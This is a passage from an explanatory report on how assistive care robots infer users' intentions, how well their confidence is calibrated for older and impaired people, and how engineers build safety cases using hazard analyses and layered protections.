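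Lidard and colleagues also assume that the possible intentions form a finite list and that the person can clarify which one she has. Both assumptions are reasonable when the question is whether a carrot goes in the vegetable bin or the orange bin, but less so when an older woman is restless and can't say why.

### When the intention is a movement

Someone who steers an assistive arm with a joystick doesn't choose from a list. She intends a particular movement, but the joystick gives only two numbers and the arm has seven joints, so software has to guess the rest. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Teleoperation*, trained a network to predict the speed of every joint along with a range for each. They then used a form of conformal prediction that adjusts the ranges as the person steers. After every step, it updates the error rate it is allowing for:

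new allowance = old allowance + 0.005 × (0.10 − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the intended movement fell outside the ranges and 0 if it didn't. Each miss lowers the allowance by 0.0045, which widens the ranges, and each time the movement falls inside the ranges, the allowance rises by 0.0005, which narrows them. Nine of these increases offset one miss, so over time the ranges contain the intended movement about 90% of the time.

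This version doesn't need exchangeability, which helps when a person's movements change during the day, but it guarantees only the long-run average miss rate. With the settings that Zhao and colleagues used, the gap between the actual miss rate and 10% is at most 181 divided by the number of steps. After 100 steps the limit is 1.81, which guarantees nothing because a miss rate can't be above 1. The limit falls to five percentage points after 3,620 steps.

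The method worked better in practice than this limit suggests. In a task of picking up a cup, the network's original ranges contained the intended movement 52.7% of the time, and the adjusted ranges 92.6%. For an atypical user who took very roundabout paths, the adjustment raised coverage from 68.8% to 90.2%. In both cases, a researcher acted as the user. Three people with technical expertise but no experience of steering robots also gave joystick directions for a recorded movement. The original ranges covered less than 10% of what they intended, and the adjusted ranges came closer to 90% but did not reach it.

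A wide range is a sign that the arm may be about to do something the person doesn't want, and Zhao and colleagues found that prediction errors were larger at those moments. But a range can be wide for two reasons. The demonstrations may differ in their goal. In one set of training data, the cup was picked up by the rim in half of the demonstrations and by the handle in the other half, so the robot should ask which the person prefers. The demonstrations may also share a goal but be imprecise on the way to it. In another set, everyone wanted the handle, so a question would be pointless and the engineers need better recordings. The method flags both situations but can't distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the arm could stop or ask after a flag, but they didn't test what it should do.

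### Act, ask or learn

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, address part of that problem by separating doubt about what the person wants from the robot's inability to do it. Their robot arm generates ten possible movements. A second network predicts what the cameras would see after each one, and a model that handles images and text describes the results in words, for example "the robot places the cup in the left bin". The model then compares the descriptions with the instruction. It can also answer "none of the above". Conformal prediction turns its probabilities into a set, and the robot responds in one of three ways:

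| Prediction set | Response |
|---|---|
| One movement | Carry it out |
| Several entries | Ask what the person wants |
| Only "none of the above" | Ask someone to guide the arm, and learn from the correction |

The model first has to account for what the person might mean. A model told to put a block in the hole on the user's "dominant-hand side" tends to choose the right-hand hole if all ten movements lead there. Yuan and colleagues make the model list the possible intentions first, including what a left-handed user would mean, and it then gives some probability to "none of the above".

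They calibrated the system on 80 cases with a target of 85% and tested it on 40. In one task, the arm had to put a cup in the correct one of two bins.

| Version | Success with clear instructions | Success with ambiguous instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original arm | 35% | 35% |
| Chooses the best description, uncalibrated | 80% | 50% |
| Calibrated, and asks | 85% | 65% |
| Calibrated, asks, and has learned from corrections | 90% | 80% |

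The final version averaged 85%, though each figure comes from only 20 trials. It still put the cup in the wrong place in four of the 20 ambiguous trials. Results were slightly below the target in simulation and in a harder task, fitting a block into a hole. Yuan and colleagues blame the difficulty of predicting precise contact. Their guarantee assumes that the predicted outcomes and descriptions are correct.

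People intervened in about 6% of the steps in the cup task, compared with 10% and 16% for two other ways of collecting corrections. Each question counts as one step, on the grounds that answering is easier than guiding a robot arm. A woman with a tremor may be unable to guide the arm, and a carer would then have to do it, so this kind of learning may take more staff time than the 6% figure reflects.

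### Long lists and empty ones

A robot can also respond to a large prediction set by collecting more evidence. *EmoRouter* (2026), an emotion-recognition system, starts with some of its data sources and uses others only if the prediction set has several members. A care robot could similarly turn on a second camera before interrupting anyone.

An empty set is harder to handle. It always counts as a miss, because it cannot contain the true intention. If the cut-off in the kitchen example were 0.45, an intention would need a probability of at least 0.55 to be included. After the hand path alone, the most probable intention, "drink", has only 0.51, so the set would be empty. In that case, EmoRouter gives its most probable answer, whereas the robot of Lidard and colleagues stops. Stopping is the better choice for a robot that touches people, provided it has a safe fallback state, because acting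 on the top answer would mean acting in a case that the method has marked as unusual.

Other researchers limit questions without conformal prediction. In some of the methods that *PACT* (2026) compares for household robots, a language model's prompt includes the robot's daily question budget and the number of questions it has asked that day, and the model then decides whether to ask another. This is easy to set up, but it gives no guarantee about how often the robot will be wrong.

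### What if her answer is wrong?

KnowNo and its successors assume that the person always picks the right option when asked. If people did so only 80% of the time, the share of right plans in the kitchen test would drop from 87% to about 75%, below the target of 85%. Ren and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and suggest adding human error to the calibration.

The assumption is safer for some users than for others. *Affordance-Based Disambiguation of Surgical Instructions for Collaborative Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2025) uses conformal prediction, calibrated on 120 examples, to decide when a robot assistant should check an instruction with the surgeon. A surgeon can usually say which instrument she meant, but an older person with dementia may give an unreliable answer.

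Some newer tests allow for mistakes in the person's answers. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026), a robot that has failed at a task can ask a simulated person why. The reply is right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. The researchers included bad replies because a person who always knew the answer would have biased the experiment towards asking. They chose the percentages themselves, so the test shows how a robot copes with imperfect answers but not how often real people give them.

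Incorrect feedback does lasting damage in methods that keep adjusting, like the one for the joystick. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026) shows that incorrect reports of whether past sets contained the truth can severely weaken the guarantee, and proposes repairs. The robot adjusts its ranges until reported misses make up 10% of its predictions. If the user reports only half of the misses, the true miss rate settles at 20%.

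A deeper difficulty is that someone has to label each calibration example with what the person wanted. For body movements, a camera can provide the label. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) builds sets that contain the future positions of a person's joints, and a moment later the camera can record where her elbow went, but it can't record what she wanted. If the labels come from her own answers and she tends to say "yes" to be agreeable, a 95% guarantee means that, 95% of the time, the list contains what she would say she wanted.

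Collecting the labels also takes time. Ren et al. and Lidard et al. both suggest that a robot could gather its calibration examples with the user at home. At ten labelled reaches a day, 400 examples would take 40 days. The user's health or habits could change during that time, so the early examples might no longer resemble the reaches the robot has to interpret.

### When one omission matters more than another

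Ordinary conformal prediction treats every missing intention as equally bad. Suppose the woman reaches out 1,000 times, and in ten of those reaches she is steadying herself because she feels dizzy. A robot that left dizziness off every list but always included her other intentions would have 99% coverage. It would beat a 95% target while missing every reach in which she was dizzy and might fall.

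Engineers can calculate a separate cut-off for each intention, as the preterm-birth study did for its two outcomes, so that dizziness has its own 95% guarantee. But they would then need at least 19 examples of dizzy spells alone. A robot that recorded ten dizzy spells in every 1,000 reaches would need about 1,900 reaches to collect them.

Angelopoulos and Bates recommend risk control when some mistakes do more harm than others, because it limits the average harm instead of counting misses. The method of Lidard and colleagues does this with any measure of harm between 0 and 1, although their experiments counted only wrong actions and requests for help. An engineer could give a missed dizzy spell a harm of 1 and a missed wish to push the cup away a harm of 0.02. Leaving dizziness off every list would then cause an average harm of at least 0.01 per reach. A limit of 0.002 would prevent this,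 because the robot could miss at most two dizzy spells in ten.

Proving that a robot meets such a low limit takes a lot of data. With the statistical test that Lidard and colleagues use, it takes about 2,300 calibration cases to show with 99% confidence that a robot's average harm is below 0.002, even if the robot does no harm in any of them. With their 400 cases, the lowest limit a robot could pass is about 0.011, and it could stay within that limit while missing every dizzy spell.

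## Does calibration hold for older and impaired users?

Calibration is an average, so a robot can be perfectly calibrated across all its users and badly calibrated for some of them. Suppose a recogniser reads 90% of users correctly 95% of the time. The other 10% have a tremor, and it reads them correctly 45% of the time. Its overall accuracy is

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90

If the system always reports a confidence of 0.90, its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, because its overall accuracy is also 90%. But it is wrong 55% of the time for people with a tremor, and a robot that acts when confidence is above 0.80 would act on every one of those mistakes. If accuracy for people with a tremor dropped from 45% to 25%, overall accuracy would fall by only two points, because they make up a tenth of cases.

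To find such a gap, engineers have to measure calibration separately for older and impaired people. The studies described below measured accuracy but not calibration. A drop in accuracy can still suggest worse calibration, because if accuracy falls by 30 points and confidence stays the same, the recogniser becomes 30 points more overconfident. Confidence might fall too, but these studies can't show whether it does.

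### From young adults to older ones

Distribution shift is a difference between the people or conditions a system learned from and those it encounters in use. Age is an obvious possible source of this shift. The WAFFLE feeding system, for instance, learned its timing from people in their twenties.

*Characterizing the Performance Gap in Human Activity Recognition for Older Adults* (Khayami, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested six designs of recogniser that use a wrist sensor to distinguish lying, sitting, standing, walking and running. The designs had F1 scores of 76–82% on 14 younger adults, averaging about 30 years old, and 34–57% on 13 adults aged 61 to 90. The designs that did best on the younger group were not the best on the older one. The recognisers in this test that were used on older adults had been trained on other older adults, so the low scores are not simply the result of training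 on the wrong age group. Recognisers trained on students also did much worse on the older adults than on the younger ones.

Age probably explains only part of the gap. The younger adults performed set activities under supervision, while the older adults wore a watch during a week of ordinary life, when "walking" included shopping and taking the dog out. *Age Differences in Estimating Physical Activity by Wrist Accelerometry Using Machine Learning* found only slight differences between age groups. *Domain Adaptation Under Behavioral and Temporal Shifts* (2022) found worse results for older adults, but suggests this was because their lives were more varied and they had labelled less of their data.

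Differences among older users may matter more than age itself. Khayami's group found that older people differed more from one another in the rhythm and vigour of their walking than younger people did, so a single correction for "older users" would fit many of them badly.

A walking aid can make a recogniser almost useless. In *Designing a Gait Recognition Algorithm for Older Adults Using Mobility Aids*, Ray, Koh and colleagues (2025) took a rule that detects walking from a wrist sensor, tested it on 17 retirement-community residents aged 70 or over, and then retuned it for them. The rule's original settings came from 1,240 healthy people, whose average age, where recorded, was about 29.

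| Walking aid | Walking detected, original settings | Walking detected, new settings |
|---|---|---|
| None (7 people) | 22% | 72% |
| Cane (5 people) | 4% | 64% |
| Rollator or walker (5 people) | 1% | 84% |

The new settings also produced far more false detections. The rule correctly ignored 75% of the time people spent on other activities, such as brushing their teeth, down from 99%. Among people without an aid, the retuned rule still detected anywhere from 10% to 100% of a person's walking. Ray and colleagues call the retuning "calibration", but the rule gives only a yes or no, without a confidence level that could be calibrated.

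A system's overall accuracy can improve while the system becomes more dangerous. In *SisFall*, a study of fall detection, detectors with thresholds set on young adults caught a smaller share of falls among older people than among young adults. Some of the detectors were still more accurate overall for older people because they raised fewer false alarms.

### Stroke, tremor and ataxia

*Activity Recognition for Persons With Stroke Using Mobile Phone Technology* (O'Brien, Shawen and colleagues, 2017) compared two sources of training data for a recogniser that used a phone worn at the waist. When trained on 15 healthy people, it recognised an average of 53% of each activity in stroke patients, compared with 75% when trained on other stroke patients. The healthy volunteers were about 30 years younger, so the comparison mixes the effects of stroke and age. But the recogniser trained on healthy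 people did worse as patients' walking became more impaired, and it more often misclassified their walking or stair climbing as staying still.

For the six patients with enough data, recognisers trained in the laboratory scored 77% when tested there on another day, but only 56% at home.

Training on a person's own data doesn't always solve the problem. *EMG-based pattern recognition approach in post stroke robot-aided rehabilitation* cites an experiment in which each stroke patient had a personal recogniser that identified six hand tasks from muscle signals. It was right 71.3% of the time for moderately impaired patients and 37.9% for severely impaired ones. If a patient's muscles produce much the same signal for two different intentions, more recordings won't separate the two intentions.

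Results are better for some movements. *Applying LDA-based pattern recognition to predict isometric shoulder and elbow torque generation* reports that 20 of 29 people with chronic stroke could produce shoulder and elbow signals clear enough for control. In *Grasps Recognition and Evaluation of Stroke Patients for Supporting Rehabilitation Therapy*, median accuracy was 87% for stroke patients and over 95% for healthy people. The gap was wider for the share of grasps correctly recognised, which was about 75% for stroke patients and 91% for healthy people. A shorter list of intentions also helps. *Evaluation of a smartphone human activity recognition application* found reasonable performance after stroke when the choices were sitting, standing, lying and walking, but worse performance when they also included stairs and small movements.

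There is less evidence for tremor and ataxia. Gaus and colleagues repaired calibration only for people who moved smoothly. *Using Mobile Phones for Activity Recognition in Parkinson's Patients* gives a reason to doubt that the repair would work for patients. Patients' walking was often less regular than healthy people's, and one patient had dyskinesia (involuntary movements), so a recogniser that relies on rhythm or vibration can make mistakes.

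### The same person on a different day

Even a recogniser trained on one person can become unreliable within hours. Liu, Zhang and Huang (2017), in *An Adaptive Classification Strategy for Reliable Locomotion Mode Recognition*, tested a powered knee on an above-knee amputee. The recogniser was about 94% accurate in the first five trials. He then took the socket off and put it back on, which probably moved the electrodes slightly, and the researchers warmed the room from 19 to 23°C. By the last trial, accuracy had fallen to 82.4%. Recognition errors made him feel unstable four times after the break, including three times while he was going down stairs. The test covered only one man on one day, but the changes were no greater than a user would meet on an ordinary morning. Muscle fatigue also changes the strength and frequency of the signals the electrodes pick up.

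Medication can produce a similar change several times a day. Many people with Parkinson's disease move fairly freely while a dose is working and more stiffly as it wears off. Suppose a recogniser is right 90% of the time while a woman's medicine is working, which is three-quarters of her day, and 50% of the time when it has worn off. Its average accuracy is 80%, so if it always reports 80% confidence, it is calibrated over the whole day but overconfident by 30 points when the medicine has worn off. Engineers could give the recogniser the time since her last dose, if someone records it reliably.

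Old calibration data gradually become less relevant as an illness progresses, but a new walking aid can make them less relevant suddenly. The walking-aid results above come from different people, so they can't show how much one person's signals change when she moves from a cane to a rollator. They do suggest that engineers should check the recogniser again before she relies on it with the rollator.

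### Do newer models know when they are wrong?

Developers increasingly build robots on foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of data and then adapted to particular tasks. A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text, while a vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands. Broader training might make these models less dependent on data from young volunteers, but their confidence can be badly wrong even without a change of user.

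In *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation*, Du, Bowman and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to predict people's next action from the same collection of kitchen videos that Gaus's team used. The model's top answer was right 16% of the time, with an ECE of 0.24. They then ran it five times on each video and used the level of agreement between runs as its confidence. Accuracy stayed at 16%, but ECE rose to 0.60 because the model often repeated the same wrong answer. Another way of combining the runs raised ECE to 0.70. This was a small, cheap model from 2025, and a current one may well predict better, so the finding about agreement is more likely to hold for newer models than the accuracy figure is.

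Asking a model how confident it is has problems too. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied parts of a vision-language model's reasoning and checked whether its stated confidence changed. The model's stated confidence in what it had seen changed little in roughly 64–73% of cases. Training meant to improve calibration made this confidence even less responsive to the reasoning, raising that share to 70–79%.

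Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested four robot models in simulation, measuring confidence from the probabilities the models assigned to their first movement. ECE ranged from 0.05 to 0.38. OpenVLA had the highest ECE in a test where it completed 53% of its tasks, which implies an average confidence of about 91%. UniVLA, however, must have been mostly underconfident on one set of tasks, because it succeeded 97% of the time with an ECE of 0.16.

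A robot's confidence in its next movement can also stay high after the task has failed, for example after it has knocked over a bottle. Zollo and Zemel found that calibration was usually best about halfway through a task and then levelled off or got worse. Averaging confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction cut OpenVLA's expected calibration error by up to about 40%.

*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimated a robot's chance of success from how closely its situation resembled successful demonstrations. On a physical robot arm, average ECE was 0.10 over 151 trials. It was highest, at 0.16, for folding a towel, which the robot managed only half the time. In simulation, always reporting the average success rate gave a lower ECE than the new method (0.017 against 0.062), but couldn't distinguish failures from successes. Huang's team recalibrated the method for each test set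 with changed objects, lighting or layout, so those results don't show how well it would work when a robot first enters an unfamiliar kitchen.

None of these three robot and video studies tested older or impaired people. The robot trials measured success at moving objects. A robot's confidence that it will fold a towel can be well calibrated even when the user wanted the towel left on her lap.

### What the remedies cost

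Engineers can calibrate each group separately. In the example at the start of this section, the robot would then report a confidence of 0.95 for most users and 0.45 for those with a tremor. This corrects the robot's confidence but doesn't make its recogniser more accurate. With a threshold of 0.80, the robot would stop making false assists for people with a tremor, but it would never help them either.

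Calibrating separately for each group also requires the robot to have health information about its users, and each yes-or-no trait doubles the number of groups. Three traits, such as tremor, dementia and use of a walking frame, make eight groups. At 200 labelled examples per group, calibration needs 1,600 in total, and people with some combinations of traits will be hard to recruit.

Better training data can improve the recogniser itself. Khayami and colleagues used a network first trained on unlabelled wrist recordings from more than 100,000 British adults, 45% of them aged 65 or over. The gap between younger and older adults was 12 points, compared with 41 for the simplest design. Someone has to collect recordings on that scale first, but developers can then reuse the network.

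Training a model on some of a person's own data helps people whose poor results the average hides. In *Towards Field-Deployable Wearable IMU Systems for Occupational Activity Recognition* (2026), a study of workers, adding 30% of each person's own recordings to the training set raised accuracy for the four worst-served people from 68.4% to 85.2%. Collecting such data from patients can be slow. The muscle-signal study of stroke patients took more than three hours per person, with an engineer and a therapist present, though it suggested that automation could reduce this to an hour with one clinician.

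Correcting only a recogniser's confidence takes less data than retraining it, but a few days of use may not provide enough. If a recogniser is right on 40 of 50 occasions, the margin of error on its 80% accuracy is about 11 percentage points either way. With 200 occasions, the margin is still between five and six points.

Some recognisers can update themselves without human help. In the amputee's experiment, Liu and colleagues alternated the fixed recogniser with one that added its own most confident answers to its training data after each trial. The updating recogniser's accuracy also dropped after the break, but it recovered to 94.3% within about 25 minutes, and the amputee reported no instability with it. This method works if confident answers are mostly right. If a user develops a tremor and the recogniser confidently labels it as reaching, it will add the tremor to its training data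 as an example of reaching.

Online conformal methods, such as the one for the joystick-controlled arm, need reports of their errors, and a person with dementia may not object to a wrong guess. Treating her silence as approval is dangerous because, with that arm's settings, each occasion without a reported miss raises the allowed error rate by 0.05 percentage points. After 200 silent occasions, the rate would double from 10% to 20%, however many mistakes the robot had made. A safer version would change the rate only when it had evidence that a guess was right or wrong, but it would adapt slowly, and mostly to the days when she was well enough to answer.

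A robot can also look for signs that its input is unfamiliar. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, make small random changes to a robot model's internal weights and compare the movements it predicts. Strong disagreement suggests that the input is unlike what the model learned from. In simulation, this detected failures better on average than the other methods they tested, and it was competitive on a real robot handling an object it hadn't seen before. The method needs no extra training, but the robot has to compute several predictions instead of one.

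A detector trained on healthy people may flag nearly everything a woman with ataxia does as unfamiliar, and the robot will then hold back all day. The warning is then most useful to the engineers, as evidence that they need recordings of her. The detector can also go out of date. *Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2026) criticises methods whose settings stay fixed to the original data for failing to adapt when conditions change.

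### How many trials does a check need?

If a robot completes 300 independent trials without an error, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its true error rate is below about 1%. A robot with a 1% error rate would still have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of completing all 300 without an error. In general, the upper limit on the error rate after an error-free run is roughly three divided by the number of trials.

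| Trials without an error | Error rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single error in the 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%. If only 10% of the trials involved people with a tremor, the evidence about them comes from 30 trials, so the error rate for them could be as high as 9.5% even with no errors in those trials.

The trials also have to resemble the use the claim covers. Three hundred reaches by one woman in a good week are weak evidence about other people, or about her when she is ill. A robot that assists her 50 times a day with a 1% error rate makes a mistake every other day on average. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take 60 days without a single error, and the count would have to restart if she got a new prescription or walking frame during that time.

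## How do engineers argue that such a robot is safe?

Engineers can't test a care robot with every user in every situation, so they combine test results with an analysis of what could go wrong and what would limit the harm. They present both in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

One hazard is that the robot starts assisting when the user did not intend to move. Suppose a robot arm on the ceiling helps an older woman out of her armchair. When she reaches for her glasses, it misinterprets the movement as an attempt to stand, the same mistake described earlier for sit-to-stand aids. This robot is invented, but the University of York's *Assistive robots in healthcare* describes a similar one called CHIRON, a ceiling-mounted prototype for frail older adults. Its developers have built preliminary models that detect the stages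 of standing up.

### Searching for hazards

Hazard analysis is the search for ways a system could lead to harm. One method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), dates from the 1960s. A team goes through a design and asks what would happen if each function deviated in the ways described by a list of guide words, such as "more", "less" and "reverse".

SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design) adapts HAZOP to computer systems. For each piece of information or service that passes between parts of the system, engineers ask whether it could be missing, arrive when nobody needs it, arrive early or late, or have the wrong value.

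STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis) assumes that accidents can happen even when every part works correctly. Engineers using it treat both people and software as controllers that give commands. They ask when a command would be unsafe, then why a controller might give it anyway, for example because feedback came late or a person misunderstood what the robot was doing.

| Method | Question about the armchair robot | Possible answer |
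|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | What if the arm pulls more than intended? | It lifts her before her feet can take her weight |
| SHARD | What if the lift comes when she doesn't need it? | The software mistakes a reach for her glasses for a wish to stand |
| SHARD | What if the lift comes early? | She wants to stand, but her feet are still on the footrest |
| STPA | Why might someone start an unsafe lift? | A carer presses "continue" because the screen says "ready" while she is still shifting in her seat |

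In the third row, the robot has recognised her intention correctly and still puts her in danger.

For robots that make their own decisions, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, recommend another check. Engineers list what is true, what the robot believes and what it could do, then work out the result of each combination. Part of such a table for the armchair might look like this:

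| Does she want to stand? | Does the robot believe she does? | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Lift | Hazard |
| No | No | Lift | Hazard, from a fault in the decision software |
| No | Yes | Wait for her to confirm | Safe |
| Yes | No | Hold back | She may try to stand alone and fall |

SACE defines the hazardous scenario by the situation (she is seated and doesn't intend to stand) and the decision (the robot starts to lift). The robot's belief is only a possible cause. Engineers who defined the hazard as "the recogniser is wrong" would overlook the case in the second row and might miss the remedy in the third, where the recogniser is wrong and nobody gets hurt.

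Hawkins and colleagues also suggest new guide words for robots, including "erroneous but credible" for information that is wrong but believable. A confident misreading of her lean is a good example, because nothing in the robot has broken and no warning light comes on.

These methods can still miss hazards. Delgado Bellamy, Chance and Caleb-Solly (2021), in *Safety assessment review of a dressing assistance robot*, warn that uncertainty about human behaviour makes it hard to achieve full HAZOP and STPA coverage of tasks such as dressing and standing up at a reasonable cost. Camilleri (2023), in *Quantifying Human-Robot Interaction by Developing a Measure for Safe Collaboration*, compared the hazards that care-home professionals identified with those from a standard analysis, and listed some that the analysis had missed. Engineers should ask carers what goes wrong when they help someone out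 of a chair before treating their own list of hazards as complete.

### MammoBot: rules that allow for human mistakes

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) shows how engineers turn hazards into requirements. It analyses MammoBot, a prototype robot with two arms that support people who can't hold the position needed for a breast X-ray. Staff can't support the patient themselves because of the radiation. The team worked with clinicians and a spinal injuries charity to map the procedure in eight steps. They then used SHARD to look for deviations at each step, and STPA to look for mistakes by the radiographer and the patient.

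Many of the hazards involved no broken part. They came from bad timing, premature actions and people misunderstanding what the robot was doing. A radiographer might approve a posture before the patient had settled, for example, or a patient might move before the arms had withdrawn. Rather than rely on training to prevent such mistakes, the team tightened the robot's 19 original requirements and added eight more. Some of the changes were:

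| Original requirement | After the hazard analysis |
|---|---|
| Respond to the radiographer within one second | Do so only once the posture is valid and the patient is ready |
| Help the patient into position to within 5 mm | Start only after the posture has been stable for a minimum time, and pause if it becomes unstable |
| Allow an immediate stop | Handle stop requests through a separate high-priority channel that nothing can bypass |
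| None | Require more than one step or source of confirmation before moving |
| None | After an interruption or unexpected movement, check the posture, path and patient's readiness again |

These rules make safety depend less on people acting at exactly the right moment or interpreting the robot correctly. They would also help the woman in the armchair. If the robot could start a lift only after her feet had carried some weight for a second and she had squeezed a handle, leaning towards her glasses would not be enough to trigger it.

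Some of the rules would be harder to apply at home. A MammoBot patient would meet the robot about once every three years, with a trained radiographer in charge. The woman in the armchair may use her robot ten times a day with nobody else there to confirm anything, and she could start squeezing the handle out of habit. MammoBot must also get the patient to acknowledge critical instructions before it continues, which is weak protection for someone with dementia. Waiting can be a problem too, because a person with weak muscles may not be able to hold a forward lean while the robot checks that she is stable.

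Stefanakos and colleagues based the analysis on a planned procedure and expert judgement, and rated the severity of hazards in words rather than numbers. They describe the requirements as a starting point for testing, not as proof of safety.

### Hazards to confidence and dignity

The MammoBot analysis has only one severity level for non-physical harm, "annoyance". The team acknowledges that small upsets can build into serious distress and that a fuller scale is needed.

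*EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024) adapts the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) to look for ethical harm. Participants take something the robot does and ask what would happen if the user got more of it than she expected, less of it, or the opposite, or if it came early, late or never. In a trial workshop, participants discussed Ari, a humanoid robot with a touchscreen. One of its imagined functions was to detect from a person's face and activity that she might be lonely, and offer to set up a video call.

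Two of the workshop's 21 entries were for hazards that the group did not find in a British standard on robot ethics. One was "erosion of confidence". If Ari wrongly infers that a woman is lonely and keeps offering calls, she may begin to doubt her own feelings. The armchair robot could have a similar effect on a woman who is already worried about her memory. After an unwanted lift, she might wonder whether she had meant to stand up and forgotten.

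The five participants also wrote the paper, and they ran out of time to cover every guide word and function. The workshop therefore shows that the method can lead people to useful questions, but not that it finds most ethical hazards or that older users would identify the same ones.

### Why a better recogniser isn't enough

Once engineers have found the hazard, they can't rely on a better recogniser alone to remove it. Even at its cautious setting, the simulated tremor device described earlier made about 20 wrong assists in every 100. At that rate, an armchair robot that assisted 100 times a day would make about 0.8 wrong assists an hour.

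Engineers rate safety functions, such as the circuit behind an emergency stop, in dangerous failures per hour. A common target for industrial robots is fewer than one per million hours. The armchair robot's rate would be about 800,000 times that limit if every wrong assist were dangerous, and still about 800 times the limit if only one in a thousand were.

If the robot relied on recognition alone and every error were dangerous, it could make at most one mistake in about 4.2 million assists and still meet the target. By the rule for error-free trials given earlier, engineers would need 12.5 million assists without a mistake to demonstrate this, which would take about 340 years at 100 assists a day.

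The comparison is rough because the two rates measure different things. An emergency stop fails when a part breaks or its software has a fault, whereas a recogniser can misread a lean while working as designed. Reliable parts therefore can't prevent such misreadings, so the rest of the robot has to keep a wrong guess from causing injury.

### Layers of protection

A limit on the arm's force and speed protects the woman even if the robot misreads her. Until her hips leave the seat, the arm could pull slowly and with no more than 30 newtons, about the weight of three kilograms. If the robot was wrong, she would feel a gentle tug and could sit back. Supporting an adult can take hundreds of newtons, so the limit has to rise during the lift. The robot should raise it only after separate sensors show that her feet are bearing weight.

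A runtime monitor is a separate component that watches the robot as it runs and limits or stops it when it breaks a rule. Here, it could cut the pull if the force passed 30 newtons while she was still seated. SACE recommends that the monitor be independent of the parts it checks, although it may use the same inputs. Sharing inputs is risky here because if a slipped cushion makes a seat sensor wrongly register that she has stood up, both the main software and the monitor may allow the stronger pull.

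Some invented numbers show how much independence matters. Suppose the robot wrongly decides to lift 20 times a day, the confirmation rule blocks 99% of those lifts, and the force limit and monitor prevent injury in 99% of the rest. If the layers fail independently, one lift causes an injury every 500 days on average.

Now suppose that in 10% of the wrong decisions she also satisfies the confirmation rule by squeezing the handle while pushing herself back in her seat. The rule can't block those two lifts a day, so about 2.2 a day reach the next layer instead of 0.2, and a dangerous lift gets through about every 46 days. Adding a second recogniser may not help much if engineers train it on the same young volunteers as the first. More generally, Hawkins and colleagues point out that duplicate parts share the same weaknesses, and that it is particularly hard to make software components fail in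 different ways.

The robot also needs a fallback state for when it declines to act or has to stop. After a fault, MammoBot's arms must go into a position with low force and low stiffness. That would suit the woman while she is still sitting. Once her hips leave the seat, the armchair robot needs a different fallback, as with a lift from bed. It has to keep supporting her and lower her back down.

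SACE also covers a middle option, in which a damaged robot keeps working but does fewer tasks. For example, a driverless shuttle that has lost its long-range sensors can still take its passengers to safety at low speed. If the armchair robot lost its floor sensor, it could switch to moving only while a carer held down a button, rather than starting lifts itself.

Engineers have to test the fallback as thoroughly as the lift. They could interrupt the movement at many heights, using a dummy as heavy as a real user, and cause some of the interruptions by cutting the power.

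### Where calibration enters the argument

The recogniser still needs evidence of its own, because too many errors would put more demands on the other layers and make the robot tiresome to use. Engineers at York developed a method for this called AMLAS, first set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). It follows a machine-learning component through six stages: defining its role in the system, setting its requirements, preparing data, training, verification and installation in the real machine.

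Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, use the example of a car that must recognise stop signs. They first work out that, to brake in time, the car must correctly detect a sign in 95% of video frames within 80 metres of it. Next they turn this and related needs into a score that engineers can measure on the trained network. Then they require the network to reach that score in rain, fog, glare and other conditions it will meet on the road.

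For the armchair robot, calibration belongs among these measurable requirements, because the decision to lift depends on a confidence threshold. One requirement could be that the user wants at least 98% of the lifts the robot proposes with 98% confidence or more. Engineers would have to measure this directly, because a low overall calibration error doesn't guarantee it. The robustness requirement would list conditions such as tremor, different chairs, and the hours when a person's medication is wearing off, instead of rain and fog.

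The data stage of AMLAS makes calibration harder to achieve and to check. Engineers ideally train the network on equal numbers of examples of each class, then verify it on data with extra difficult cases. Both choices help them find mistakes but change how often each intention appears. The fall detector described earlier became severely overconfident because half of its training examples were falls. A test full of difficult cases can also make a well-calibrated recogniser look overconfident. To support a claim about calibration, engineers therefore need another set of recordings in which people lean, reach and stand as often as they do in daily life.

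AMLAS also requires the verification data to be independent of development, so that developers can't tune the recogniser to pass its final test. Mathematical proof can sometimes supplement testing by showing that no small change to an input will alter the answer. Paterson and colleagues note that such proofs don't yet scale to many networks used in industry.

AMLAS is mainly for networks that engineers train on labelled examples before use. It does not directly cover reinforcement learning, which the lifting robot AIREC used, although *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to do so. It is also not primarily for large language models, like the one in the feeding robot FEAST. A robot that keeps learning from its user at home would need more than AMLAS, because its recogniser would change after engineers had verified it.

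### Putting the case together

SACE covers the whole robot and has eight stages, from defining where it will operate to verifying the finished system. At the top of the safety case is the claim that the robot is sufficiently safe. Engineers divide this into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence that someone can inspect, and usually draw the result as a diagram. For the unwanted lift, the main steps might be:

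| Step | Armchair robot |
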